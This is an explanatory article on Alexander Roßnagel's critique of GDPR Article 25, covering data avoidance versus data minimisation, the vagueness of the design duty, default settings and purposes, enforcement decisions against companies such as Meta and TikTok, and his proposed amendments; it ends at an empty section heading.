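# Alexander Roßnagel on data protection by design and by default under Article 25 GDPR

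## Roßnagel's case for data avoidance and what Article 25 requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person. It has applied in every member state since 25 May 2018. Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into the systems they use and to set those systems to use data sparingly by default.

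Alexander Roßnagel, a German scholar of technology law, argued for a duty of data protection by design long before the GDPR existed. He welcomes Article 25 as an innovation but finds it too vague, too heavily qualified and addressed only to the wrong party. His criticism rests on the older and stricter principle of data avoidance (*Datenvermeidung*), which requires whoever plans a system to choose both its purpose and its construction so that it needs as little personal data as possible.

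### Roles and duties in the GDPR

The GDPR assigns duties by role. A controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, and the data subject is the person the data are about. Independent public bodies called supervisory authorities enforce the rules.

When a town takes bookings for its swimming pool through an app, the town is the controller, the company that hosts the bookings is a processor, and the swimmers are the data subjects. The software firm that wrote the app is its manufacturer, and the GDPR gives manufacturers no duties in that role. If the firm also hosts the bookings, it has a processor's duties for the hosting.

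Both duties in Article 25 fall on the controller:

- Article 25(1) contains data protection by design, which Roßnagel calls *Systemgestaltung*, system design. When controllers choose their means of processing, and again while the processing runs, they must take technical and organisational measures that put the GDPR's data protection principles into effect. The article gives pseudonymisation as an example, which means replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere. It also lets controllers weigh cost and several other factors.
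- Article 25(2) contains data protection by default. Controllers must preset their systems to process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data a system collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The pool's app could not, for instance, show a swimmer's bookings to the public unless the swimmer chose that.

Article 5 sets out the principles, including data minimisation in Article 5(1)(c), which limits personal data to what the chosen purpose requires. Roßnagel's criticism of the GDPR on this point concerns the choice of purpose.

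### Why he wants the law to reach the technology first

Roßnagel has spent decades at the University of Kassel, where he led the project group on constitutionally compatible technology design (provet). In 2005 he helped found the university's interdisciplinary research centre for information systems design, ITeG. The Hessian state parliament elected him data protection commissioner in December 2020, initially for five years, according to *Alexander Roßnagel wird Datenschutzbeauftragter des Landes Hessen* (2020), a press release from Forum Privatheit, the privacy research network for which he was spokesman. He took office on 1 March 2021 and so heads an authority that enforces the article he criticises. The initial five years ended in early 2026, but an organisation chart from his office, HBDI (2026), still names him as commissioner on 20 August 2026.

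According to the University of Kassel's profile *Prof. Dr. jur. Alexander Roßnagel*, legal aims such as freedom, self-determination and democracy become real in a society shaped by technology only if technical systems implement them too. This idea connects his research with his office. The title of his 1993 book, *Rechtswissenschaftliche Technikfolgenforschung* (legal research into the consequences of technology), describes the research programme.

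When he was elected, Roßnagel made a more practical version of the argument. German constitutional law recognises a right to informational self-determination, which lets people decide in principle who learns what about them. He said digital systems interfere with that right more and more intensely, while making the interference harder to notice and to resist. Citizens understand less and less of what happens to their data, even as companies and public offices learn more about them. A ban helps only if somebody detects the breach and pursues it, but Forum Privatheit reported his view that nobody needs to prohibit, prosecute or punish what a system cannot do.

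Roßnagel also makes a historical argument, which his 2018 essay *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* sets out in three stages. Data protection law took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, when clerks typed data from paper forms into machines in computing centres, and people mostly knew who held which data about them. In the second stage, worldwide networks created a social space in which every act leaves traces. German lawmakers responded in the 1990s with multimedia laws that introduced two principles, data economy and data protection through technology, but these laws could apply only within national borders. In the third stage, sensors and learning systems in cars, homes and everyday objects carry data processing into the physical world, where nobody can switch it off.

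At that point, Roßnagel argues, the classic safeguards fail. Nobody will read a thousand privacy notices a day. A system meant to learn its user's habits will build profiles whatever its original purpose was. If people rely on data stored by the objects around them to supplement their own memory, almost any stored item might one day prove necessary, so a rule against unnecessary storage excludes very little. This argument is as much a forecast about technology as a reading of law, and it explains why he puts so much weight on decisions made before any data is collected.

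### Data avoidance in German law

German law contained a version of the idea two decades before the GDPR applied. In *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design*, Pierre Dewitte finds the word "design" (*Gestaltung*) in a 1997 statute on teleservices, roughly today's online services. Anyone designing or selecting technical equipment for such services had to aim to use as little personal data as possible, or none. In 2001 the legislature put a nearly identical rule into section 3a of the Federal Data Protection Act and extended it to all systems that process personal data.

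Neither rule was tied to the role of controller. Dewitte considers this an advantage, because the organisation that uses a system is often not the one that designed it. Article 25, by contrast, binds the controller, and Roßnagel objected in a footnote to his 2018 essay that it addresses the user of the technology instead of the manufacturer.

Also in 2001, Roßnagel wrote a report on modernising data protection law for the Federal Interior Ministry, together with the computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann and Hansjürgen Garstka, then Berlin's data protection commissioner. They submitted it in November. According to Garstka's own office, LfD Berlin (2002), the attacks of 11 September had set off a debate about the role of data protection that made public discussion of reform seem ill-timed. The law that introduced section 3a dates from May 2001, so the report cannot have been its source.

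The broader reform did not follow. In *Modernes Datenschutzrecht in Europa*, Roßnagel (2013) wrote that the need for it had not shrunk since the 2001 report and that everything had only got worse. He was complaining about German data protection law as a whole, by then spread across well over a thousand statutes, not data avoidance in particular.

### How avoidance differs from minimisation

The fullest comparison of the two principles comes from Roßnagel and Geminn (2019), in *Evaluation der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung aus Verbrauchersicht*, the evaluation of the GDPR that Roßnagel and his fellow lawyer Christian Geminn wrote for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv). In this 2019 consumer report they describe data minimisation as a continuation of the necessity principle in the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. It works in this order:

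1. The controller chooses a purpose and is free to shape it.
2. The law asks which personal data are necessary as a means to that purpose.
3. The controller may process those data and no others.

This sequence never requires the controller to revisit the first step. As the two authors read section 3a, data avoidance begins at that step. When settling the purpose, the controller must already consider how to avoid personal data and must choose a purpose that needs as little of it as possible. The controller must then choose and build the system with the same aim. The necessity test applies only afterwards, to any remaining data.

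Their example is billing. A provider that charges for the use of a service should choose the billing procedure that needs the least personal data, a point they credit to the 2001 report. They do not describe specific procedures, but an online newspaper archive that charges by the article can illustrate the point.

Suppose the publisher decides to send each reader an itemised monthly invoice. Whenever somebody opens an article, the server records the account, the article, the time and the price. After a year the publisher has a list of everything each customer has read, including articles on debt, depression or a particular political party. Data minimisation prevents the publisher from demanding a date of birth or tracking the reader's location, since an invoice needs neither. But it still allows the publisher to keep the reading list, because an itemised invoice must show each article.

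Data avoidance starts with asking whether the publisher needs itemised invoices at all. With a flat monthly fee, the server only has to check that an account has paid. The publisher still knows who its subscribers are, but it no longer needs to record what they read for billing.

Prepaid vouchers can further limit what the publisher learns if they use a technique called a blind signature. Without it, a publisher that sells a reader ten vouchers, each good for one article, could record the voucher numbers and match them to the reader later. With a blind signature, the reader's computer generates a random voucher number and disguises it mathematically. The publisher takes payment and signs the disguised number without seeing the real one. The computer then removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid for the original number. When the reader spends the voucher, the publisher can verify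 its signature and check that the number hasn't been used before, but it cannot tell which sale the voucher came from. The cryptographer David Chaum published work on untraceable payments of this kind in the early 1980s, which Dewitte places among the technical origins of data protection by design. The option was therefore realistic in 2001, although a publisher would also have to avoid identifying readers by other means, such as their network addresses.

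These alternatives have drawbacks. A flat fee charges occasional readers more per article, and anonymous vouchers make refunds and disputed charges harder to handle. Data avoidance therefore extends to business decisions that data minimisation leaves to the controller. Roßnagel sees this as the principle's advantage, though a publisher could fairly call it an intrusion.

The gap between the two principles also depends on how the controller words the purpose. If the publisher's purpose is "itemised invoicing", the log is necessary. If it is only "getting paid for articles", the log might fail a strict necessity test as well, because other methods achieve this with less data. Roßnagel and Geminn's argument is strongest where controllers may define their purposes narrowly and in their own favour.

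### Whether the two principles are the same

Many German commentators treat the principles as equivalent. Roßnagel and Geminn, who disagree, list six works that take this view. One is by Florian Jotzo and Jan Philipp Albrecht, who was the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the GDPR. The others are by Benedikt Buchner, Horst Heberlein, Eike Michael Frenzel, Heinrich Amadeus Wolff and Stephan Pötters. Roßnagel and Geminn support their own view with an earlier article by Roßnagel and a commentary by Tobias Herbst.

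They reply that the terms are closely related in everyday speech but differ in law, because only avoidance requires questioning the purpose. The text of Article 5(1)(c) supports them, since it measures necessity against the purposes of the processing and does not tell the controller how to choose those purposes. Their reading of the old law is more open to challenge. The 2001 wording of section 3a referred to designing and selecting systems. Extending it to the choice of purposes is an interpretation, for which the 2019 consumer report cites Roßnagel's own 2011 essay on data avoidance and the literature collected there.

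Roßnagel and Geminn accept that one could, at most, derive a duty of data avoidance from recital 78, which lists minimising the processing of personal data among the measures that serve Article 25. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the GDPR's articles, and they guide interpretation without imposing duties. They also say that avoidance can follow from the principle of proportionality, under which any interference with a fundamental right must stay as small as possible. A court that applied proportionality strictly to the publisher's log might reach the same result as section 3a. Roßnagel and Geminn still want data avoidance written into Article 5 for legal certainty.

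By their own account, section 3a carried no sanction, was unspecific, and had about as little practical relevance as one can imagine. German consumers therefore lost little everyday protection when the GDPR displaced it. The old law also offers no evidence that a duty of avoidance changes how companies build their systems, because the duty was never really tested: a company that ignored section 3a risked no fine.

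An express rule in Article 5 would remove that excuse, because a company that breaches the GDPR's basic principles can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But fines would not make the principle more specific, so a supervisory authority would still have to show that a flat fee or vouchers were realistic for the newspaper archive's publisher before penalising it for itemised invoices.

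## Why Roßnagel considers the design duty in Article 25(1) weak

Roßnagel thinks Article 25(1) lets most controllers escape the duty of data protection by design, because it sets a goal, leaves the means to the controller, and adds a long list of qualifications. An authority that wants to penalise a controller for a system that collects too much data has to show what the controller should have built instead, which is hard to do under such an open rule.

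### The wording of Article 25(1)

The town with the swimming-pool app is the controller, and its duty begins when it chooses and configures the booking software. The duty lasts as long as the pool takes bookings, so the town has to keep checking the system after launch.

The town's technical and organisational measures must be "appropriate", serve the data protection principles "in an effective manner" and build the necessary safeguards into the processing. Article 25(1) mentions pseudonymisation and data minimisation only as examples. For the pool, a technical measure might be software that deletes each booking a week after the visit, and an organisational measure might be a rule on which employees may open the booking list.

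When choosing measures, the controller takes several factors into account:

- The state of the art is the technology currently available on the market.
- The cost of implementation counts too, but the paragraph sets no price above which a measure becomes unreasonable.
- The nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing include how many people it affects, what they expect and what the controller wants to achieve.
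- Risks to people's rights and freedoms count according to their likelihood and severity. A leaked list of swimmers would usually do less harm than the same people's leaked medical records.

Article 25(1) does not rank these factors or explain how to trade one against another.

### Soft wording and broad qualifications

In the 2019 consumer report, Roßnagel and Geminn call data protection by design a special innovation of the GDPR, but they object to almost every part of its wording. They find the duty very softly phrased because the German text reads "trifft der Verantwortliche" (the controller takes). This is their weakest objection, because German statutes routinely express duties in the present tense and the equally authentic English version uses "shall implement".

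Their complaint about missing detail is stronger. Recital 78 adds only that the controller "should" adopt internal policies and measures. Its examples are as general as the article: minimising and pseudonymising data, being transparent, letting data subjects monitor the processing, and improving security. A town could not learn from them how long it may keep a swimmer's booking.

Roßnagel and Geminn also argue that the qualifications are extremely hard to determine and weigh, which gives the controller very wide discretion. They conclude that data protection by design is usually neglected in practice because the duty is vague and the qualifications are broad.

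Roßnagel and Geminn see the same problem inside companies. For example, a retailer's data protection staff might ask for customer accounts that delete old orders automatically. Management can reply that the change costs too much, that old orders pose little risk and that no standard shop software offers the function. Each reply is based on a factor in Article 25(1), and the staff have no specific rule to cite against it. Roßnagel and Geminn concede that abstract wording keeps the law open to new technology, but it also invites disputes over meaning, which they expect controllers and manufacturers to win against consumers.

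The two authors cite Roßnagel's own 2018 essay for their claim that the duty is usually neglected. Their report draws on legal literature, court decisions, authorities' reports, conferences and conversations, but it contains no survey of controllers to show how often this happens. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations commissioned the report to support its own position in the GDPR's first official evaluation, due in 2020. The authors therefore examine the law from the consumer's side and do not estimate what stricter rules would cost controllers. Roßnagel had already published the core of his view before the commission, so the commission does not explain it. Germany's federal government also called in 2019 for more specific rules by sector and risk.

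### Technology neutrality and unequal risks

Roßnagel and Geminn trace the vagueness to the drafting principle of technology neutrality. Under recital 15, the protection of personal data should not depend on the techniques used, so that nobody can evade the law by switching to a new one. They accept a moderate version of this principle, in which legislators should not write rules for one version of a technology, because such rules soon become outdated or block improvements. But legislators can regulate functions that persist as technology changes, such as logging, profiling, deletion and anonymisation. In *Moving Data Protection Forward* (2024), Roßnagel and Geminn add tracking, facial recognition and scoring to the functions that need their own rules, and judge that the GDPR "has almost completely failed in this regard".

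They argue that this makes the law neutral towards risk as well. The same abstract provisions apply to a local craftsman's customer list and to companies whose business is analysing data on millions of people. The consumer report quotes the data protection authority of the German state of Saarland, which heard small businesses and clubs complain that they faced the same requirements as large corporations and social networks.

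Viviane Reding, the EU commissioner responsible for the original proposal, had defended the abstract wording. She argued that legislators should not try to settle every data protection question of the next 20 years, and wanted courts, supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Board, the authorities' joint EU body, to fill in the detail. Roßnagel and Geminn reply that controllers interpret the rules first, and in their own interest. The supervisory authority in Schleswig-Holstein, another German state, reported that some large non-European providers behaved from the GDPR's first day as if the law had become much laxer. The EU's Court of Justice can correct such readings, but a ruling takes years, and by then the technology in dispute may be obsolete.

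The charge of risk neutrality applies less well to Article 25(1) than to the rest of the GDPR. The article's factors include the likelihood and severity of risk, so a craftsman may do less than a social network. The qualifications that Roßnagel and Geminn criticise make this difference possible. They answer that the GDPR takes account of risk only to reduce controllers' burdens. In their view, it contains no rule that prohibits an especially risky function or permits one only if the controller brings the risk under control.

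To show that the EU can write more specific law, they cite its 2015 regulation on eCall, the system that automatically calls for help after a car crash. The regulation contains data protection rules written specifically for eCall.

### Fines for an abstract duty

An authority can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 25. That is half the ceiling for breaches of the principles in Article 5. Both ceilings are far above the €300,000 maximum under the old German law, when authorities mostly imposed four-digit fines.

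Roßnagel and Geminn welcome the higher fines but doubt that authorities can use them safely. EU and German law require legislators to define an offence clearly enough for people to know what conduct it covers. Roßnagel and Geminn agree with critics who consider the GDPR's main offences too vague to support fines in the millions. A controller accused under Article 25(1) could argue that it weighed cost and risk as the law allows and reached a different result from the authority.

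They consider only the fine for disobeying an authority's order reliably workable. It has the same ceiling as the fine for breaching Article 5. An authority could, for instance, order the newspaper publisher from the billing example to delete its reading logs 30 days after each invoice. If the publisher did not comply, the authority would have to show that the order was enforceable and that the logs still existed, but would no longer have to prove what "appropriate" means.

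This route gives companies little reason to design carefully at the outset, because a company that waits for an order pays nothing for the years before it. Roßnagel and Geminn do not discuss this problem, but they do acknowledge that wealthy companies will probably fight any large fine through several courts, which ties up the authorities' staff and money.

### The Board's guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDSA in German) adopted a first version of its guidance on Article 25 on 13 November 2019, two weeks before the date on the consumer report. The final version, the EDSA's *Leitlinien 4/2019 zu Artikel 25 Datenschutz durch Technikgestaltung und durch datenschutzfreundliche Voreinstellungen* (2020), addresses part of the criticism.

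The Board treats effectiveness as the core of data protection by design. State of the art, cost and the other factors help the controller decide whether a measure is suitable, but they are not goals in themselves. On this reading, the retailer's management could reject one method of deleting old orders as too expensive, but it would still have to find another effective way to protect its customers. Controllers must also keep up with technical progress and be able to show that their measures work, either with figures, such as a fall in complaints or faster replies to data subjects, or by explaining how they assessed the measures.

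However, the Board states in its guidelines that Article 25 does not prescribe particular measures. It accepts any measure that suits the processing, from advanced technology to basic staff training. The retailer's staff can therefore insist on a result, but they cannot cite a rule that requires automatic deletion.

### Enforcement up to early 2023

The broadest test of Roßnagel's judgment comes from Michelakaki and Barros Vale (2023), in *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default*, a study for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum. They found over 150 decisions that mention Article 25 and selected those they considered most important. They describe 82 decisions by authorities and 10 court rulings from before March 2023, although their conclusion mentions more than 130 analysed cases. Their study can therefore show what authorities are able to do with the article, but not how many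 controllers ignore it and go unpunished.

Michelakaki and Barros Vale conclude that the cases contradict the belief that Article 25 is too vague to enforce. Some decisions do count against Roßnagel. The Italian authority fined the operator of Bologna airport €40,000, rejecting its argument that encrypting the data in its whistleblowing application would cost too much. The same authority based a finding under Article 25 on design alone when it warned the telephone company Iliad about a sign-up process that forced customers to consent to marketing, even though the company had not used any data for that purpose.

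Many of the other cases concern security failures discovered after an attack. The Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo kept patient records on a server without a firewall, and the authority fined it €608,000 after hackers stole them. The Polish online retailer Morele.net protected its customer database with only a username and password and was fined about €660,000. In both cases the authority also found a breach of Article 32, the GDPR's separate rule on security. An authority can punish an obvious fault like a missing firewall without Article 25. It is harder to decide how little data a booking system or an invoice needs, and these cases do not show whether Article 25(1) can settle that question.

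Where no accepted standard exists, authorities tend to be less precise. The Italian authority told TikTok that asking users their age and monitoring their behaviour did not keep young children off the platform, and ordered it to introduce suitable barriers without specifying which age checks would suffice. The Belgian authority ruled on five cases of unlawful data use for electoral purposes and found a breach of Article 25 in only one. Roßnagel and Geminn had described this kind of uncertainty, although the authorities did act.

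Michelakaki and Barros Vale also report that the British authority audited 11 groups of schools with their consent. It found that 72% had not documented or explained their measures for minimising and pseudonymising data, and that 54% had not made privacy part of their project and risk management. The sample is tiny, and a school may take measures without documenting them, but the result is consistent with Roßnagel's suspicion that controllers neglect the duty.

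### The Meta scraping decision and who builds the system

The Irish regulator's 2022 decision on data scraping at Facebook is the hardest case for Roßnagel's view. Facebook let users find friends by entering a phone number or email address. Outsiders could enter random numbers, see which users they belonged to, and build a directory linking names to numbers. A dataset covering 533 million users later appeared online.

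Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that it had limited the rate of searches and employed a team to counter scraping, and that this was industry best practice. Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that the regulator found this insufficient. It held that, given the scale of the processing and the severity of the risk, Meta should have adopted stronger measures, such as returning several similar profiles instead of one exact match, and detecting automated searches. It fined Meta €265 million, including €150 million for breaching Article 25(1).

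The decision shows that the qualifications can also count against a controller. The scope and risk of Meta's processing raised the standard it had to meet, and the regulator described measures that would have met it. The regulator also imposed a fine in the hundreds of millions without relying on the offence of disobeying an order, which Roßnagel and Geminn had thought was the only safe basis for a fine.

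But Meta writes its own software. In 2019, Roßnagel and Geminn had singled out social networks as the case where Article 25 could work in theory, because the controller either is the manufacturer or can dictate terms to it. They added that the networks had so far ignored the duty in practice. The Irish decision made this remark outdated but largely did not address their main concern, which was controllers who depend on other companies' products.

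Authorities also fine such controllers, usually for failing to supervise a contractor. Rome had to pay €800,000 over parking meters that another company operated, because the city had not told its contractors how to handle drivers' data or how long to keep them. A Polish loan company paid about €250,000 because it had not regularly checked how its processor looked for security weaknesses, one of which exposed the data of some 140,000 clients. These cases show that a controller cannot hand its responsibility to a contractor, but not that it can obtain a better product if the market offers none. The Bologna airport case comes closest to a penalty for the design of somebody else's system, since a processor managed the application, but encryption is a standard feature that a buyer can reasonably demand.

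The record to early 2023 therefore shows that Article 25(1) can be enforced. It supports the view that authorities can use the article against obvious security faults and against companies that control their own software, but that the article gives other controllers little guidance before something goes wrong.

### Ways to make the duty specific

Roßnagel and Geminn want rules that translate the general duty into requirements for particular technologies and sectors. Some rules could regulate a function wherever it occurs, for example by requiring that people can understand and check decisions made by algorithms. Others could regulate a field of use, such as connected cars, where they could require a display before the car processes certain data and let the driver intervene. The consumer report also suggests that systems should in principle keep personal data with the data subject and send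 only anonymised or pseudonymised data to central servers.

They would keep the GDPR as the general law and put most of this detail elsewhere. Until legislators act, they want the Board and the national authorities to specify the duty step by step. In the 2024 policy paper, Roßnagel and Geminn propose making this one of the Board's official tasks, which it would carry out by issuing guidelines, recommendations and best practices for each technology and sector.

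This remedy is weaker than their criticism would suggest. Their proposed text of Article 25(1) adds manufacturers and a reference to children but keeps every qualification they criticise. The Board's guidelines are not binding, as they note in the policy paper. The retailer's data protection staff could strengthen their position by citing a guideline on deleting old orders, but management could still object to the cost. Only sector-specific legislation like the eCall regulation would rule out that objection.

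The American privacy researchers Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good have proposed a more technical rule that would require the use of mature privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit what a system can reveal or learn. The blind signatures in the newspaper example are one such technology, and an authority could check fairly easily whether a publisher uses them. A rule of the kind Roßnagel and Geminn favour would require paid archives to offer a way of paying that leaves no record of what people read, and the publisher could choose between vouchers and a flat fee. This fits better with their view that law should regulate functions rather than particular techniques, but the authority would have more to assess.

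Current practice offers limited support for requiring privacy-enhancing technologies. According to Michelakaki and Barros Vale, the Board holds that these technologies may not be enough on their own to satisfy Article 25. The authorities in their study seldom assessed them and more often recommended familiar measures like encryption and pseudonymisation. Somebody would also have to decide which technologies are mature and update the list as they change. Roßnagel and Geminn want to give the Board much the same work.

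## Default settings under Article 25(2) and the controller's choice of purpose

Article 25(2) governs the settings that people find when they first open an app or switch on a device. Until somebody changes those settings, the controller may process "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose of the processing". The duty limits four things:

- **Amount:** the controller may not collect extra details because they might be useful later.
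- **Extent:** it may not analyse or combine the data more than the purpose requires.
- **Storage period:** it must delete the data once the purpose no longer requires them.
- **Accessibility:** it must restrict who can see the data, and it may not open them to an indefinite number of people unless the data subject takes some action.

Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that data protection authorities reached opposite conclusions under Article 25 about two universities that supervised online exams during the pandemic. Bocconi University in Milan used software that recorded, among other things, which applications students had open. It kept the data for five years, and for another twelve months after any legal dispute. The Italian authority considered this excessive and fined the university €200,000. The IT University of Copenhagen had looked for the least intrusive product on the market. Its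 software recorded video, sound and the screen only during the exam, and the university deleted the recordings after 21 days. The Danish authority approved. Both universities had the same narrow purpose, so the authorities could assess how much data it required.

As worded, Article 25(2) is stricter than Article 25(1). In *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung verbessern*, the book version of their consumer report, Roßnagel and Geminn (2020) point out that Article 25(2) has none of the first paragraph's qualifications, such as cost and the state of the art, and they also consider it more definite. A controller that finds a privacy-protective default too expensive can rely only on the word "appropriate", which describes the measures it must take and does not lower the standard those measures must meet.

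### How a broad purpose weakens the rule

Roßnagel and Geminn object that Article 25(2) measures default settings against the purpose of the processing, which the controller alone sets, in its own interest. They argue that the rule largely loses its effect if the controller defines its purposes broadly.

An Austrian ruling from 2020 supports them. A consumer organisation had challenged the standard terms of two car rental companies under Article 25(2). According to Michelakaki and Barros Vale, the Supreme Court held that the provision only obliges controllers to take certain measures, so a contractual clause cannot breach it. A consumer group therefore cannot use Article 25(2) to challenge a broad purpose in a company's standard terms.

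Suppose the operator of a weather app lists three purposes in its privacy notice: local forecasts, improving the app and personalised advertising. A forecast requires the name of a town, or a rough location while the app is open. Personalised advertising can use far more data, because a record of someone's movements may reveal visits to a gym, a clinic or a place of worship. The table compares the defaults the operator could defend under Article 25(2) alone with those Roßnagel and Geminn want.

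| Data | Present Article 25(2), read alone | Defaults limited to the main service |
|---|---|---|
| Town or rough location while the app is open | On | On |
| Precise location in the background | On, if the operator says advertising requires it | Off |
| Log of places for which the user requested forecasts | Kept for advertising and for improving the app | Deleted once the forecast has loaded |
| Advertising identifier, a number by which advertisers recognise the phone | On | Off |
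| User's location visible to the public | Off | Off |

Only the last row is the same for a reason unrelated to the operator's purpose. The ban on public access applies whatever that purpose is.

### Limits that other rules place on purposes

The middle column overstates the operator's freedom, because other rules also limit it. Article 5(1)(b) requires purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate. "Improving the app" may be too vague to meet this requirement, but "personalised advertising" is clear enough. The rule restricts unclear purposes more than broad ones.

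Article 6 is a greater obstacle because it requires a legal basis for all processing. One basis is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the data subject. Roßnagel and Geminn fear that a company could write advertising, profiling or the transfer of data to third parties into the contract and then declare the data necessary. They argue that German law on unfair standard terms would not stop this because it does not review the main subject of a contract. Others object that consumers are free to enter contracts that disadvantage them. Roßnagel and Geminn reply that the state must limit this freedom where people depend on a service and the provider has much more power. They propose allowing only processing that is "objectively necessary" for the contract, a test the European Data Protection Board had already adopted in guidelines in 2019.

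The EU's Court of Justice has since come close to this position. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), it held that processing based on a contract must be objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to that contract, and that the controller must show why the main subject of the contract cannot be achieved without it. It also held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. In January 2025, it applied the contract test to a French railway company that required customers to state whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame", and found that this was not indispensable to selling a train ticket.

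The weather app's operator would therefore probably need consent for personalised advertising. Consent requires an active choice, so the advertising functions would have to stay off until the user agreed. The EU's ePrivacy Directive leads to the same result for the advertising identifier, because it requires consent before a company reads information from a user's device, unless the information is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. That exception already works much like the test Roßnagel and Geminn want for defaults.

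Even consent does not make every use of the data lawful. In a case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that data minimisation prevents a social network from using all the data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. Under the same principle, the weather app could not keep years of records of its users' movements simply because advertisers find them useful.

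For advertising, existing law therefore resolves much of the objection, though mostly outside Article 25(2). In April 2024, nine months after the *Meta* ruling, Roßnagel and Geminn still proposed adding "objectively" to Article 6. The addition would now mainly confirm the case law.

Their objection is stronger for purposes that rest on the controller's "legitimate interests", another legal basis in Article 6, where the controller weighs its own interests against the user's. Roßnagel and Geminn expect companies to overestimate both how much data they need and how important their interests are. This is corrected only afterwards, if a user notices the processing and takes action. The weather app's operator might keep its log of requested places to see where forecasts load slowly. Anonymous counts might serve just as well, but the log would stay on by default until somebody challenged it.

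### The proposed changes to Articles 5 and 25

Proposal 3 in the 2024 policy paper would add data avoidance to data minimisation in Article 5(1)(c). Controllers would have to process personal data in systems "whose selection and design are geared towards the goal" of using as little of it as possible.

Breaching a duty of data avoidance in Article 5 would be punishable, unlike breaching the old German rule, because Article 83(5) applies the GDPR's higher fines to the basic principles in Article 5. The new duty would also strengthen controllers' existing duties to be able to demonstrate that they follow the principles, under Article 5(2), and to build the principles into their systems, under Article 25(1). The weather app's operator would have to explain why it chose a system that logs locations when one that collected less data was available.

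Proposal 27 adds two sentences to Article 25(2). One requires controllers to take the purpose into account "in a way that as few personal data as possible are processed". The other requires particular attention to children's need for protection in default settings.

The first of these sentences achieves less than intended. Roßnagel and Geminn asked in 2019 for the purpose to be limited to the functionality of the service, and the 2024 paper explains that defaults should depend on what is necessary to provide the main service. Neither "functionality" nor "main service" appears in the proposed text. An operator could accept the new sentence, keep personalised advertising as a purpose, and promise to use as little data for it as possible, but that minimum might still be a profile of the user's movements.

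The German wording in the 2020 book is somewhat better because it refers to the variant (*Ausprägung*) of the purpose that requires the least data. An authority could argue that advertising has a variant that needs less data, such as showing umbrella advertisements to everyone in a rainy town. The operator would reply that this is a different purpose from its own, which is *personalised* advertising. The English version doesn't mention variants, which makes the authority's argument harder to make.

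The proposed Article 5(1)(c) has a similar gap. Roßnagel and Geminn want data avoidance to govern the choice of purpose, but their text mentions only the selection and design of systems. A court would have to read the choice of purpose into it, as they did with the old German rule. They could have closed the gap in both articles with a phrase they use elsewhere. Article 25(2) could, for example, limit defaults to data "objectively necessary" for the service the user has requested.

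### Who decides what the main service is

Even with better wording, someone would still have to identify the main service. This is easy for a basic weather app, which people install to see the forecast. It is harder if the app also warns users of approaching storms wherever they are, which requires the phone's location in the background. The operator may switch on background location by default if these warnings belong to the main service, but if they are an extra, the user has to request them. A social network could similarly argue that its main service is a personalised feed, which requires extensive data on what each user reads and watches.

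The controller would make the first decision, as it does now with purposes. But an authority or court could test that decision against what the service does for the user, and would not have to accept the purpose stated in the privacy notice. The *Meta* ruling already uses this approach for contracts and places the burden of proof on the controller.

Roßnagel and Geminn would reduce the uncertainty through guidance. They want the Board to issue guidelines on Article 25(1) that would also cover defaults, and in their book they also consider national legislation for particular technologies and rules drawn up by industry associations. A guideline on weather apps could settle whether storm warnings count as an extra. Companies that combine many services in one app, which are often the ones with the most data, could still argue about what counts as an extra.

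### Children and public-by-default accounts

Roßnagel and Geminn argue for adding a mention of children to Article 25(2) because children accept preset values even more readily than adults, as they concentrate on using the device or service. Nobody can assume that children notice a default or understand what it means for their privacy. Roßnagel and Geminn count six GDPR provisions that give children special consideration, and Article 25 is not among them. They consider the change particularly important for social networks, where Instagram alone reached 73% of German 14- to 17-year-olds in 2018.

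Regulators have nevertheless protected children under the present text. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2022) fined Meta €405 million over Instagram. It had opened its inquiry in September 2020, partly because of information from the American data scientist David Stier. Users aged 13 to 17 could open business accounts, which displayed their email addresses or phone numbers. The inquiry also covered a setting that made children's personal accounts public by default, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC reprimands Meta and issues compliance order* (2022). Meta replied that the fine concerned "old settings" it had updated more than a year earlier and announced an appeal, according to IAPP's *Irish DPC issues 405M children's privacy fine against Instagram* (2022).

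The Irish authority had opened a similar inquiry into TikTok in September 2021. Clifford Chance's *Instagram hit with historic GDPR fine* (2022) notes that the inquiry covered public-by-default settings for users under 18 and age checks for children under 13. In September 2023 the authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly because the default settings let anyone see what children posted. TikTok challenged the decision in court.

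These cases weaken the argument that Article 25(2) needs a separate sentence on children, an addition that Roßnagel and Geminn themselves describe as a clarification. They do less to weaken the objection about purposes, because both companies had exposed children's data to an unlimited public, the one default that Article 25(2) prohibits whatever the purpose. Even if a social network's declared purpose is to help people share their lives with the world, an account can be public only if the user chooses that setting.

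Authorities differ in how they apply even this part of the rule. Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that the Irish authority expects controllers to address potential risks before any harm occurs. The Austrian authority refused to act for a man who complained that a public repository exposed his data, because he could not show that anyone had accessed it improperly.

The Irish cases suggest that a default rule works best when it specifies the setting it forbids. Legislators could treat background location or advertising profiles the same way as public accounts. Roßnagel and Geminn come close to this with proposal 7, which is meant to prohibit the use of children's data for marketing or for personality and user profiles. In their book, they want the ban to apply even if a parent consents. The sentence they propose is narrower. It would only provide that the rule in Article 8(1) on children's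 consent to online services "shall not apply" to such uses, so it does not expressly forbid the weather app's operator from building an advertising profile of a child on another legal basis.

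## Binding manufacturers: the proposed amendments and their reception

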